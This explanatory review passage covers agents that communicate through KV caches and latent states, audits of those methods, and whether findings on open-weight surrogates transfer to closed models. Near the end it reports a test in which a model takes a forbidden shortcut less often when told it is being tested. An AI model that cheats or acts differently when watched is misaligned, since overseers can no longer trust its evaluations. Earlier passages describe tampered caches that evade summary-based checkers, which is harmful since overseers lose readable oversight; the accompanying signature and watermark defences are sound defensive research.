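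Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless, and they prove that the receiver gets the same result from the cache as it would from processing the same inputs itself. This is true of any KV cache that a model reuses, and the proof doesn't show that the latent thoughts are useful. The latent thoughts have no equivalent in text. The rest of the cache comes from ordinary text, and sending that text would also be lossless, but the receiver would have to repeat the processing.

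### Why it is easier with identical models

Copies of the same model use the same matrices to compute queries, keys and values, so the receiver's queries match the sender's cached keys. Different models' caches can be incompatible even when they have the same shape. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B both store eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token in each layer, but each model learned its own matrices, so Qwen's queries wouldn't match Llama's keys.

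Even with identical models, the software has to keep track of positions. Most current models encode a token's position by rotating its queries and keys by angles that grow with the position. If $R(t)$ is the rotation for position $t$, the attention score between a query at position $s$ and a key at position $t$ depends on

$\left(R(s)\,q\right) \cdot \left(R(t)\,k\right) = q \cdot R(t - s)\,k$

The score therefore reflects how far apart the two tokens are. When software joins two agents' caches, both contain a token at position 1, which makes the distances wrong.

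*Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) puts the receiver's instructions first and the sender's cache after them. If the instructions have 50 tokens and the cache has 200, the cache has to move from positions 1–200 to 51–250. The software rotates each of the sender's keys by a further $R(50)$, which is correct because $R(50)\,R(t) = R(t + 50)$. The values stay the same, since only queries and keys contain a rotation.

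This corrects the positions but not the content. If the receiver had processed everything as one text, the sender's tokens would have attended to the receiver's instructions, and their keys and values would be different. Jin and colleagues therefore treat a joined cache as only approximately equivalent to text, and use the same model for every agent. When agents work in a chain, software can avoid both problems by loading the sender's cache first, then processing the receiver's instructions. This doesn't work when several agents have prepared their caches in parallel.

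### Connecting different models

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) train a network that translates one model's KV cache for a different model. The sending model (the Sharer) and the receiving model (the Receiver) both process the same prompt. Their tokenizers may split it differently, so the software matches each Receiver token to the corresponding Sharer token, choosing the longest if there are several. It also pairs the models' layers, starting with the last layer of each and working backwards until one model has no layers left.

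For each pair of layers, a trained network called a fuser combines the Receiver's cache $C_n$ with the Sharer's cache $S_n$:

$C_n' = C_n + g_n\, F_n(C_n, S_n)$

$F_n$ projects the two caches into a form the Receiver can use and adjusts the strength for each attention head. The gate $g_n$ can take values between 0 and 1 during training but is either on or off afterwards, so some layers receive nothing from the Sharer. Adding the result to $C_n$ preserves what the Receiver itself computed.

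Fu and colleagues kept both models frozen and trained the fusers on 500,000 examples of prompts and answers to make the right answer more likely. The gradient goes from the Receiver's output back through its layers to the combined cache, then into the fusers. It doesn't have to continue into the Sharer, so training requires reading, writing and gradients for the Receiver but only reading for the Sharer.

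The fusers can be almost as large as the models they connect. Those from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B have 478 million parameters, compared with 596 million in Qwen3-0.6B, the Receiver. Each set of fusers works for only one pair of models in one direction, so connecting each of five models to all the others would take 20 sets.

In Cache-to-Cache, the Receiver already has the whole prompt and gains only another model's processing of it, whereas the cache in LatentMAS can contain documents that the receiver has never seen.

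### How large the messages get

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with eight key-value heads each. For every position, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number:

$36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \times 2 = 147{,}456 \text{ bytes} = 144 \text{ KiB}$

A cache of 40,000 positions takes up about 5.5 GiB. The table compares this with other messages between two copies of the same model.

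| Message | Size per position | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| Text of 500 tokens, stored as four-byte numbers | 4 bytes | 2 KiB |
| AC, one hidden state | 8 KiB | 8 KiB |
| CIPHER or Interlat, 500 vectors | 8 KiB | 3.9 MiB |
| LatentMAS, 40,000 positions | 144 KiB | 5.5 GiB |

The cache is much larger than a text message partly because it covers everything the sender has processed, including long documents, while the message contains only what the sender wrote. Sending 5.5 GiB over Wi-Fi at 300 megabits per second takes more than two and a half minutes. Sending it between processors in the same machine at 450 gigabytes per second takes about 13 milliseconds.

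A cache takes up space in the receiver's context window, however fast the connection is. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack*, Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) gave three agents at least 40,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles each and had a fourth answer a question about them. The three full caches put at least 120,000 positions into the fourth agent's context, which never left Qwen3-8B enough room to answer. Sending full caches also defeats the purpose of dividing up the articles, since one agent ends up with all of them.

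### Sending less of the cache

One way to reduce the size is to send fewer layers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, describe an earlier method, KVComm, that sends half the layers, chosen by how much attention they receive. Their own method, KITE, sends only one. To find it, they first run the receiver with the full cache and record its last-layer hidden states $h_t$ at each of $T$ steps. They then give it the cache of a single layer $l$, make it produce the same tokens, and measure how much its hidden states change:

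$D_l = \dfrac{1}{Td} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert h_t - h_t^{(l)} \right\rVert^2$

KITE uses the same layer for every later task, the one with the smallest average change over 350 medical and mathematical questions. For Qwen3-8B, one layer takes up 4 KiB per position, so sending only that layer reduces the message from 5.5 GiB to about 156 MiB. The number of positions stays the same, so KITE doesn't free up any of the receiver's context.

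Dropping positions saves memory and context. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) applies this to LatentMAS. As Rossi and colleagues describe it, the method selects positions by how much attention they get from the sender's latent thoughts. This favours positions that were important for the sender's own work, which may not be the ones the receiver needs.

CacheBack, a method from Rossi and colleagues, selects what to send based on the receiver's question. The sender processes its documents and generates 40 latent thoughts. It then appends the question, and the software measures how much each word of the question attends to each earlier position.

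A simple average over the question can miss important details. Suppose a question has ten tokens. One of them attends to position A with a weight of 0.5, and the others ignore it. All ten attend to position B with a weight of 0.06. B has the higher average, 0.06 compared with 0.05, although A may contain exactly the fact that one part of the question asks for. CacheBack corrects for this by favouring positions with uneven attention. For a single attention head, and without the smoothing it applies across neighbouring positions, the score is

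$\text{mean} \times \left(1 + \dfrac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}^2}\right)^2$

The term in brackets is 10 for A and 1 for B, so A scores 5 and B scores 0.06. The software keeps the highest-scoring passages up to a fixed limit, along with the first position and all 40 latent thoughts.

CacheBack then sends one input vector for each selected position instead of that position's keys and values. The receiver processes these vectors from the first layer and computes its own keys and values at the new positions, so it doesn't need to rotate the sender's keys. If the sender keeps one position in 16, a message of 40,000 positions shrinks to 2,500 vectors, or about 20 MiB.

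Most of these vectors are ordinary token embeddings from the sender's documents. Rossi and colleagues point out that the sender could transmit these as token numbers and use vectors only for the latent thoughts, which would make the message a further 75 times smaller, approximately. The message would then consist mostly of excerpts from the documents, selected by the sender's attention.

### Why a closed API blocks both ends

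A text API accepts and returns only text, so a closed model can't send its hidden states or cache to another model, or load another model's. All of these methods therefore require the weights of both models.

| Method | Access to the sender | Access to the receiver | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Read all token probabilities, feed vectors back in | Insert input vectors | None |
| AC | Read one hidden state | Change one hidden state | None, or one matrix per pair |
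| Interlat | Read last-layer hidden states | Insert input vectors | A small network |
| LatentMAS | Read the KV cache, feed hidden states back in | Load a KV cache | None |
| Cache-to-Cache | Read the KV cache | Read and change the KV cache | Fusers, with gradients through the receiver |
| CacheBack | Read attention, feed hidden states back in | Insert input vectors | None |

A researcher could run a rough version of CIPHER in one direction, from a closed model that returns logprobs to an open-weight receiver. They could take the closed model's 20 most likely tokens at each position and average the receiver's embeddings for those tokens. The two models' vocabularies would have to match, and the closed model would still continue from the token it chose instead of the average.

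The idea behind CacheBack is easier to imitate through an API. Rossi and colleagues note that a sender can also tailor a text report to the receiver by writing it in response to the receiver's question. An API user can pass that question to the sender and ask for exact quotations and any alternative answers the sender considered plausible. The sender still has to write all of this out, and it can't report everything in its hidden states.

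Many providers offer prompt caching, which saves computation but doesn't let agents pass a KV cache to each other. The provider can store the keys and values for the start of a prompt and reuse them, but only for later prompts that begin with the same tokens. This makes the later requests cheaper and faster, but the model gets nothing from the cache that it wouldn't have computed from the text. The cache stays on the provider's servers, and users can't add latent thoughts to it, combine two agents' caches or load one into another model. Liu therefore distinguishes reusing a cache to avoid repeated computation from sending one as a message.

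A provider could build latent communication on top of this system by letting one request generate latent thoughts, saving the resulting cache under an ID, and starting another request from it. Copies of a closed model could then work together as in LatentMAS without users seeing any activations, much as Aleph Alpha's customers steer with vectors they never see. To connect the closed model to a different one through Cache-to-Cache, the provider would have to reveal the model's cache if it is the sender, or compute gradients or train the fusers if it is the receiver.

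## Does communication through internal states work better than text?

A provider would have reason to build such a system only if agents did better with caches than with text. So far, the clearest advantage is speed. Gains in accuracy are small when every agent can read the whole question. They look larger when agents hold different documents, but much of that benefit seems to come from choosing the right passages, which agents could also send as text.

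### What LatentMAS gains

Zou and colleagues used nine benchmarks in maths, science, medicine and programming to compare LatentMAS with teams of the same models that communicated in text. They report average gains for LatentMAS of 2.8% when the agents worked in a chain and 4.6% when several specialists reported to a summariser. LatentMAS was also 4 to 4.3 times as fast.

The detailed results for the Qwen3 models don't support Rossi and colleagues' description of these gains as percentage points. Across 24 comparisons between LatentMAS and text for each arrangement, the average difference is about 1.5 points for the chain and 0.8 for the specialists. Single results range from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 5.4, with the largest gains in programming. The two AIME maths tests have only 30 problems each, so a gain of 3.3 points on either is one more problem solved.

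The speed advantage is much more consistent. In LatentMAS, all agents but the last generate at most 80 latent thoughts each, while agents that communicate in text often write thousands of tokens. With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the text-based chain took 1,739 seconds and LatentMAS took 543. A single model took 449 seconds, but it solved only 81.1% of the problems, compared with 92.3% for the text-based chain and 93.8% for LatentMAS.

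LatentMAS changes both how agents think and how they communicate. Zou and colleagues tested each change separately with Qwen3-8B. The table also includes the fully text-based chain from their main results.

| Agents think in | Agents send | GSM8K | Programming (MBPP+) | Medicine (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 92.3% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Text | Caches | 90.1% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Latent thoughts | Last 128 tokens of decoded text | 85.5% | 66.4% | 65.9% |
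| Latent thoughts | Caches | 93.8% | 74.6% | 75.3% |

For agents that think in text, sending caches instead of text lowered accuracy on all three tests. For agents that use latent thoughts, caches scored much higher than text, but each agent in the text version could pass on only 128 tokens. Cheng, Das and Ramnath point out in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) that the fully text-based chain beat this limited version every time, so the limited version's low scores aren't good evidence against text.

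### CacheBack and the value of good excerpts

Rossi and colleagues introduced CacheBack in a September 2026 paper and tested it on 50 tasks from FanOutQA. Each task requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, such as the highest elevation in each of the five largest US states. As with full caches, three agents read the articles and a fourth answered. In the text baseline, the first three agents wrote reports in response to the same query that CacheBack uses to select positions. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every required fact.

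Qwen3-8B got 40.7% of the tasks right with text and 55.3% with CacheBack, which sent a quarter of each sender's positions. The median time per task fell from 612 to 192 seconds. (The researchers submitted all 50 tasks at once to a machine with eight H100 processors, so these times include waiting.)

The gain in accuracy is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 28.0 points. Sending a quarter of the positions was also the best of seven settings on these same 50 tasks, so luck probably helped. When CacheBack sent one position in 16, which is the 94% reduction in the paper's title, accuracy was 46%. Three other model families gained between 7.3 and 20.7 points at their selected settings. The average gain over all four was 13.5 points, with an interval from 6.5 to 20.3, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

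The result may have little to do with better communication through internal states, though. At the setting that scored 55.3%, the three senders together passed on at least 30,000 positions, of which only 120 were latent thoughts. The rest, over 99% of the message, came from the prompts and articles, which the senders could have passed on as text, using token IDs, without loss.

One of their experiments suggests that the excerpts matter far more than the latent thoughts. When they replaced the query used for selection with an unrelated question about a small-business loan, accuracy dropped from 46% to 23%, even though the senders still passed on one position in 16, including all of their latent thoughts. With no messages at all, the receiver got 19% right. The latent thoughts therefore did very little without the right excerpts, although they may help when the receiver has both.

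Sending only some positions can even work better than sending all of them. With Ministral 3 14B, the receiver got 44% right when it had every position and 59% when it had one in 32. This didn't hold for Gemma 4 12B, which scored 62% with every position and at most 61% with a selection.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the receiver CacheBack's excerpts as plain text, without latent thoughts. If that works about as well, users of closed models could get most of the benefit too. An open-weight model would read the documents and select passages by attention, and a closed model would receive those passages in an ordinary prompt. In the paper's text baseline, the senders instead wrote reports in their own words, which contained 89.5% of the required facts, compared with 95.8% for CacheBack's excerpts.

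### Messages about the wrong question

A message can raise accuracy without telling the receiver anything about the question. In July 2026, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested LatentMAS for this. They gave the receiver each question under four conditions:

- with no message
- with the sender's message about that question
- with the sender's message about a different question from the same benchmark, of similar length
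- with a message about the right question that the receiver had generated itself, using the same amount of computation

Everything else stayed the same. If $A$ is the receiver's accuracy, the total effect of the sender's message splits into two parts:

$A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{wrong}} - A_{\text{none}}) + (A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{wrong}})$

The first part is the effect of a message about the wrong question, and the second is the additional effect of the right content. Zhang and Emu averaged the results from four wrong messages for each question to reduce the influence of any one of them. The effects below are in percentage points.

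| Model and test | Questions | Runs | Total effect | Wrong message | Added by right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60 | 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 80 | 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 | 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
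| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 | 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, communication lowered accuracy by only one point because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. Receiving a cache at all, tested with a message about the wrong question, lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content recovered 5.17 of those points. The 95% confidence intervals for both effects exclude zero, so the receiver was using the content of the message. With the larger model, both effects changed sign.

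On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, LatentMAS raised the smaller model's accuracy by 15 points. Messages about a different problem still raised it by 8.33 points, so the right content added 6.67 points, with an interval from 0.42 to 12.50. The larger model gained 10 points, but the right content added only 1.88 of them, with an interval that includes zero. The intervals for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, also include zero.

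The fourth condition tests whether a separate sender is necessary. On GSM8K, the smaller model did two points better with its own message than with the sender's, a difference that could easily be chance. On MATH-500, the larger model did 10 points better with the sender's message than with its own (interval 2.50 to 20.00). It also did 10 points better with the sender's message than with no message, so its own message about the right problem didn't help, while messages about other problems helped by about eight points. Useful mathematical content can't explain this pattern. The 10-point difference is only four problems out of 40 in a single run, so the result needs repeating.

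### Why the wrong message can help

A larger audit from August 2026 points to one explanation. Cheng and colleagues tested LatentMAS on 500 questions per benchmark, with five runs of each. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, Qwen3-8B scored 64.2% without a message, 74.8% with a message about a different question and 75.2% with a message about the same question. Nearly all of the 11-point gain therefore came from having a message at all, regardless of which question it was about.

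Much of this gain may come from better formatting. Without a message, the scoring software couldn't find a valid answer in 554 of 2,500 responses and counted them as wrong. With the right message, this happened only 34 times. Valid answers rose by 520 and correct answers by 275, so better formatting could account for the whole improvement. A cache from another question still contains the sender's instructions and an example of the same kind of task, which may be enough for the receiver to give a valid answer. Something similar could have happened on MATH-500, where Zhang and Emu stopped each response after 2,048 tokens and gave no credit for unfinished ones.

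In other cases a message did not help the receiver. Qwen3-8B did about as well without one on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. Qwen3-4B did better without one, scoring 95.6% on ARC-Challenge compared with 88.3% when it received the sender's cache.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the right message could have an advantage over a wrong one as large as 2.8 points, the average gain reported for LatentMAS. They ruled this out in all seven tests with Qwen3 models. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with either message, while Qwen3-4B scored 1.52 points higher with the right one (90% interval 1.08 to 1.96). Zhang and Emu also found an advantage for the right message, but a much larger one of 5.17 points. Cheng and colleagues' figure is the better estimate because their sample was larger.

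### When the receiver lacks the facts

On these benchmarks the receiver has the whole question, so another agent has little information to add. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a test in which only the sender had the necessary facts. The sender received a list of four made-up names, each paired with a made-up code word, and the receiver had to identify which name went with a given code word.

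With the sender's cache, Qwen3-8B got all 1,500 answers right. With the cache from an irrelevant list, it got 23% to 25% right, about what guessing would give. With the cache from another question's list, accuracy fell to 11%, because about 64% of the receiver's answers were the ones that list implied. So a KV cache can carry specific facts. But the receiver also got everything right when it had the list as text, so the test doesn't show that caches work better than text.

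The same test gave very different results for two other methods. With KVComm, which sent data from 11 of the model's 36 layers, accuracy was 32% with the right message and 23% with a wrong one. With Cache-to-Cache, it was 23% with either. Cache-to-Cache may be unsuited to this test because its developers trained it on cases where both models had the same prompt.

Receivers can also use a message's content in diffusion language models, which start with masked text and revise it over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) trained small networks that let two copies of one such model, Dream-7B, exchange messages of four vectors with 128 numbers each. They used 1,000 eight-option science questions that each required two facts, and gave one fact to each agent.

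The receiver answered 72.6% of questions correctly without messages and 80.8% with the right messages. With messages from a question that had a different answer, it answered only 46.8% correctly. The gap between right and wrong messages is 34.0 points (95% interval 30.7 to 37.2). This gap is smaller than the one in the test with made-up names, but far larger than the gaps that the audits of LatentMAS found on ordinary benchmarks.

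Most of that gap comes from the wrong messages, which lowered the score by 25.8 points, while the right ones raised it by 8.2. This makes sense because training encouraged each message to identify the correct option, so a message from another question points to a wrong one. The agents had also learned to use the channel and held different facts, whereas LatentMAS involves no training and its agents usually all see the question. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

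Accuracy also depended on when and how often the agents exchanged messages. With one exchange, just before the receiver answered, it rose to 87.8%, seven points higher than with four exchanges. But in a task where one agent had to ask for a code and the other had to look it up, accuracy was only 10.8% with a single late exchange, compared with 100% with repeated exchanges. Gazzaev and colleagues leave a comparison with text for future work, so it isn't known whether agents that wrote their facts down would have done as well.

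Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, do make that comparison. They divided the evidence for 65 questions among several specialists, all copies of Qwen3-4B, which reported to a coordinator. The coordinator answered 22 questions exactly when it received full caches and 15 when it received text. The statistical support for this difference is weak, but it is stronger for the difference in a partial-credit score, which was 0.486 with caches and 0.369 with text. In 10 of 21 correct cases they examined, removing the cache of one essential specialist changed the answer. Caches also did better than text with Qwen3-8B and on a larger benchmark, so latent communication looks most promising for accuracy when the evidence is split among agents.

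It's hard to learn more by pooling these studies. Liu warns against ranking methods by their published gains, because the papers use different models, hardware, text lengths, baselines and measures of speed.

### Losing the readable record

When agents communicate in text, people can read the messages to find out where a mistake came from. A cache is a very large set of numbers, which people can't read in the same way. Activation oracles might be able to describe its contents, but they often get details wrong.

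Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode", in which each agent also writes a text answer from the same context while it generates its latent thoughts. They checked by hand 100 of these texts, written for GSM8K problems. The text was right in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and it contained an error in 18 of the 20 where the final answer was wrong.

That makes the texts useful for finding likely mistakes, but they aren't translations of the latent thoughts. The agent produces the texts and the latent thoughts from the same prompt and cache, so both will tend to be right on easy problems and wrong on hard ones. Their agreement would look much the same even if they had reached their results in different ways. Writing the extra text also takes time, so debug mode reduces the speed advantage.

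### Altered messages and mixed channels

An unreadable message is also harder to check for tampering. In Brito and Baquero's system, each specialist sends a short readable summary along with its cache. They found that an attacker who alters the cache can change the coordinator's answer or make it useless while the summary still looks normal, so a checker that reads only the summaries misses the attack. Filters that look for unusual caches caught crude changes but failed against attackers who accounted for them.

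A cryptographic signature worked better. The sender's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the cache, the summary and details such as the sender's identity and the session. If any of these change in transit, the code no longer matches. This check accepted all 774 unaltered messages and rejected all 295 altered ones. It doesn't protect against a compromised specialist, because a harmful cache from that specialist would carry a valid signature.

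Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, instead put the mark inside the cache, as a pattern of small changes that only someone with the key can verify. They found the mark in all 1,500 transfers they checked, with no false alarms, and saw no significant loss of accuracy on four benchmarks. On GSM8K, for example, accuracy was 92.4% with the mark and 92.0% without it. The method can also show which layers someone has altered, and checking marks from earlier agents can help locate a compromised agent in a chain. It only partly solves the problem of an agent misusing its own key. A valid mark shows where a cache came from, but it doesn't show whether the sender understood its documents correctly.

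Mixed channels keep some messages in text. Liu suggests using text wherever people need to oversee the work or different organisations have to cooperate, and latent messages for intermediate steps between closely linked agents when speed matters. Final answers and the reasons for them would stay readable.

Text can also serve as a fallback. In one test with 100 questions, Brito and Baquero's system got 47% right with unaltered caches. When the signature check rejected altered caches, the coordinator got 46% right by using the affected specialist's readable summary instead, and 45% by ignoring that specialist.

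But their results also show that nothing guarantees a summary will agree with the cache sent alongside it. CacheBack could avoid most of this problem by sending its excerpts as token IDs. People could then read nearly everything the receiver gets and compare it with the original documents, and only the 40 latent thoughts from each sender would remain unreadable.

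## Do findings on open-weight models hold for closed ones?

Researchers who want to understand a closed model often study an open-weight surrogate and assume that the results apply to both. This assumption is fairly reliable for general findings, such as that steering can change a model's behaviour, but much less reliable for specific ones, such as which sentence in a prompt determined an answer or how strongly a direction affects behaviour.

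Two models can be alike in their answers, in the parts of the input they rely on, or in their internal mechanisms. Suppose a bank uses a closed model to assess loan applications, and an auditor finds an open-weight model that rejects the same applicants. The open-weight model relies on income, but the closed model could still be relying on postcodes, which often correlate with income. The auditor can't rule this out by studying the open-weight model. Even if both models rely on income, they may process it differently, and a steering vector or probe built for one might not have a counterpart in the other.

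### Same answers, different reasons

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured such similarities across eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Three were closed: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers needed logprobs, so they left out Claude and the GPT-5 family.

Their main test, BoolQ, has 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a short passage to read. For each question, they calculated the model's log-odds:

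$\ell = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$

A positive value means that the model favours "yes". An API that returns logprobs for the most likely tokens is usually enough to calculate this. Log-odds also reveal something about the model's internals. If $z$ is the final hidden state after rescaling, and $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ are the two answers' vectors in the last weight matrix, each logprob is $z \cdot u$ minus a constant that is the same for every token. Subtracting one logprob from the other removes the constant:

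$\ell = z \cdot (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})$

The log-odds therefore measure the hidden state along one direction, even in a model whose hidden states outsiders can't see.

To find out what an answer depends on, Chlenski and colleagues used leave-one-out attribution, which removes one piece of the input and measures the change in log-odds. Take the sentence "Penguins are birds that cannot fly" and the question "Can penguins fly?" Without "cannot", the sentence says that penguins fly. Two models might react as follows (the numbers are invented):

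| Model relies on | Log-odds, full sentence | Log-odds without "cannot" | Attribution of "cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence | −4 | 3 | −7 |
| What it learned in training | −4 | −3 | −1 |

Both models answer "no" with the same confidence, but only one of them got the answer from the sentence.

Chlenski and colleagues compared each pair of models using $r^2$, the squared correlation. This value is 1 if a straight line predicts one model's values perfectly from the other's, and 0 if the values have no linear relationship. The table shows the median over pairs of models.

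| Pairs | What they removed | $r^2$, log-odds | $r^2$, attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sentences | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| One open-weight, one closed | Sentences | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| All | Single words | 0.72 | 0.17 |

The models agreed much more on answers than on what the answers depended on, especially for single words. Noise doesn't explain the low agreement on sentences, because repeated measurements showed that $r^2$ could have reached at least 0.91. The models' log-odds also agreed more than their attributions did in 360 of 385 comparisons across seven test settings.

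GPT-4o's log-odds correlated about as closely with those of Llama 3.3 70B ($r^2$ = 0.85) as with those of GPT-4.1 ($r^2$ = 0.84), even though GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the same developer.

### When both models are right

The two models' log-odds agree partly because both usually get the answer right. Suppose model A's log-odds for "yes" are 4, 5 and 6 on three questions where the answer is "yes", and model B's are 5, 6 and 5. On three "no" questions, both have the same numbers with a minus sign. Over all six questions, $r^2$ is 0.97. Within either group of three it is 0, because B is not generally more confident on the questions where A is more confident.

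Chlenski and colleagues found a milder version of this when they split the BoolQ questions by correct answer:

| Questions | $r^2$, log-odds | $r^2$, attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Answer is yes, both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Answer is no, both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

When both models are right, they agree more on which sentences matter than on how confident to be. Some of the drop in the log-odds column occurs because keeping only questions where both models lean the same way leaves less variation to compare. Agreement on attributions is probably higher because a correct answer usually depends on the sentence that contains it, while a model can go wrong in many ways. This makes a surrogate more useful for explaining a closed model's correct answers than its mistakes, which are often what an auditor cares about most.

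A surrogate can also indicate which of its explanations are likely to hold. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage influenced GPT-4o most. In the third of prompts where a single piece of the text supported the answer most strongly, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the other two thirds, it was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the good cases.

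### Why attention is a poor guide

Chlenski and colleagues could also compare attention patterns in the smaller open-weight models, and found them very similar. The average attention each sentence received had a median $r^2$ of 0.90 between models. Even a Qwen model with half a billion weights, whose answers often differed from the others', attended to much the same text. But attention in one model explained less than 1% of the variation in another model's attributions.

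A high attention share doesn't show whether the information it carries makes "yes" or "no" more likely, or whether later layers use it at all. The attribution of a sentence depends on how its removal changes the final hidden state:

$\Delta \ell = \lVert \Delta z \rVert \, \lVert u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}} \rVert \cos\theta$

Here $\Delta z$ is the change in the hidden state, and $\theta$ is the angle between that change and the yes-minus-no direction. The models tended to agree on which sentences changed the hidden state a lot (median $r^2$ of 0.84 for the size of $\Delta z$), but agreed poorly on how far the change pointed towards either answer (0.20 for $\cos\theta$).

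Similar attention maps are therefore weak evidence that two models work the same way. Removing text from the input and checking whether the answer changes is a better test here, and it doesn't require the closed model's weights.

These results come from questions with a few fixed answers, and they may not apply to long answers or to models that reason before answering. Leave-one-out attribution also measures only which parts of the input a model relies on, so two models with the same attributions could still calculate the answer differently.

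### Do features and steering vectors transfer?

Evidence about shared mechanisms comes partly from moving steering vectors between open-weight models. Researchers can't simply copy a vector from model A to model B. As Ramesh and Li did for communicating agents, they fit a matrix $M$ that translates A's hidden states into B's:

$h_B \approx M h_A + b$

A steering vector is a difference between hidden states, so the constant $b$ cancels:

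$(M h_A^{+} + b) - (M h_A^{-} + b) = M\,(h_A^{+} - h_A^{-}) = M v$

Adding $Mv$ to B's hidden states then tests whether the direction has the same effect there. A linear probe needs a map in the opposite direction. If $h_A \approx M' h_B + b'$, the probe's score in A is

$w \cdot h_A \approx (M'^{\top} w) \cdot h_B + w \cdot b'$

so $M'^{\top} w$ is the matching probe for B. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses both rules. It fits the maps without any of the texts used to define the concept, so a transferred direction can work only if the models represent the concept in corresponding ways. Success still doesn't prove that the two representations are identical.

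Transfer often works between related models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes using small models to find steering vectors for larger ones in the same family. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports successful transfers among Llama 3 models and among GPT-2 models, provided that the models' token-scoring matrices have similar geometry.

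Success with one concept doesn't guarantee success with a similar one, though. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that change the language a model answers in and transferred them from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. For some languages the transferred vector worked about as well as the larger model's own, while for others it had little effect.

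Transfer between model families seems harder. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), a refusal direction from a small Llama model worked well in larger Llama models but much less reliably in Qwen models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a more encouraging result: language models and image models agree approximately up to a rotation. It fits the rotation on one set of concepts and tests it on others. Allowing only a rotation makes the test stricter, because a rotation can't stretch some directions and shrink others to improve the match.

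None of this directly tests a closed model, because fitting $M$ requires hidden states from both models. The closed model also usually comes from a different family than the surrogate. OpenAI and Google publish weights for some models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4, but outsiders can't check how closely these models resemble GPT-6 or Gemini internally.

### How far behind open-weight models are

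A surrogate may also be less capable than the model it stands in for. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was about three months behind the closed frontier. Raschka based this on when a public closed model had first reached the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Weights | Score | Days behind |
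|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | Open | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (US) | Open | 323 | 177 |

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the skill. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the gap on its general index had averaged four months since January. Later in the year, it found gaps of six to seven months in hacking ability and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

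The models whose internals researchers study tend to be much older than the newest open-weight models. SteerScope uses Gemma 2, AuditBench uses Llama 3.3 70B, and many of the comparisons in *Surrogate Fidelity* involve Qwen 2.5, all from 2024. These models are closer to two years than three months behind the current frontier. One reason is the cost of the hardware needed to run newer models. Amazon Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights, for example, would take up about 2.2 terabytes of memory at 16 bits each.

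An old model is fine for studying how attention moves information from one word to another, or for developing a new kind of probe. It can't show a behaviour that appears only in stronger models. In November 2026, a LessWrong user tested whether Claude cheats less when it knows it is being tested (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The task was designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

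Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about as high as Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, so a researcher with the best open-weight model might have found no effect either, though models with equal scores can behave differently. The experiment was also quick and covered only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

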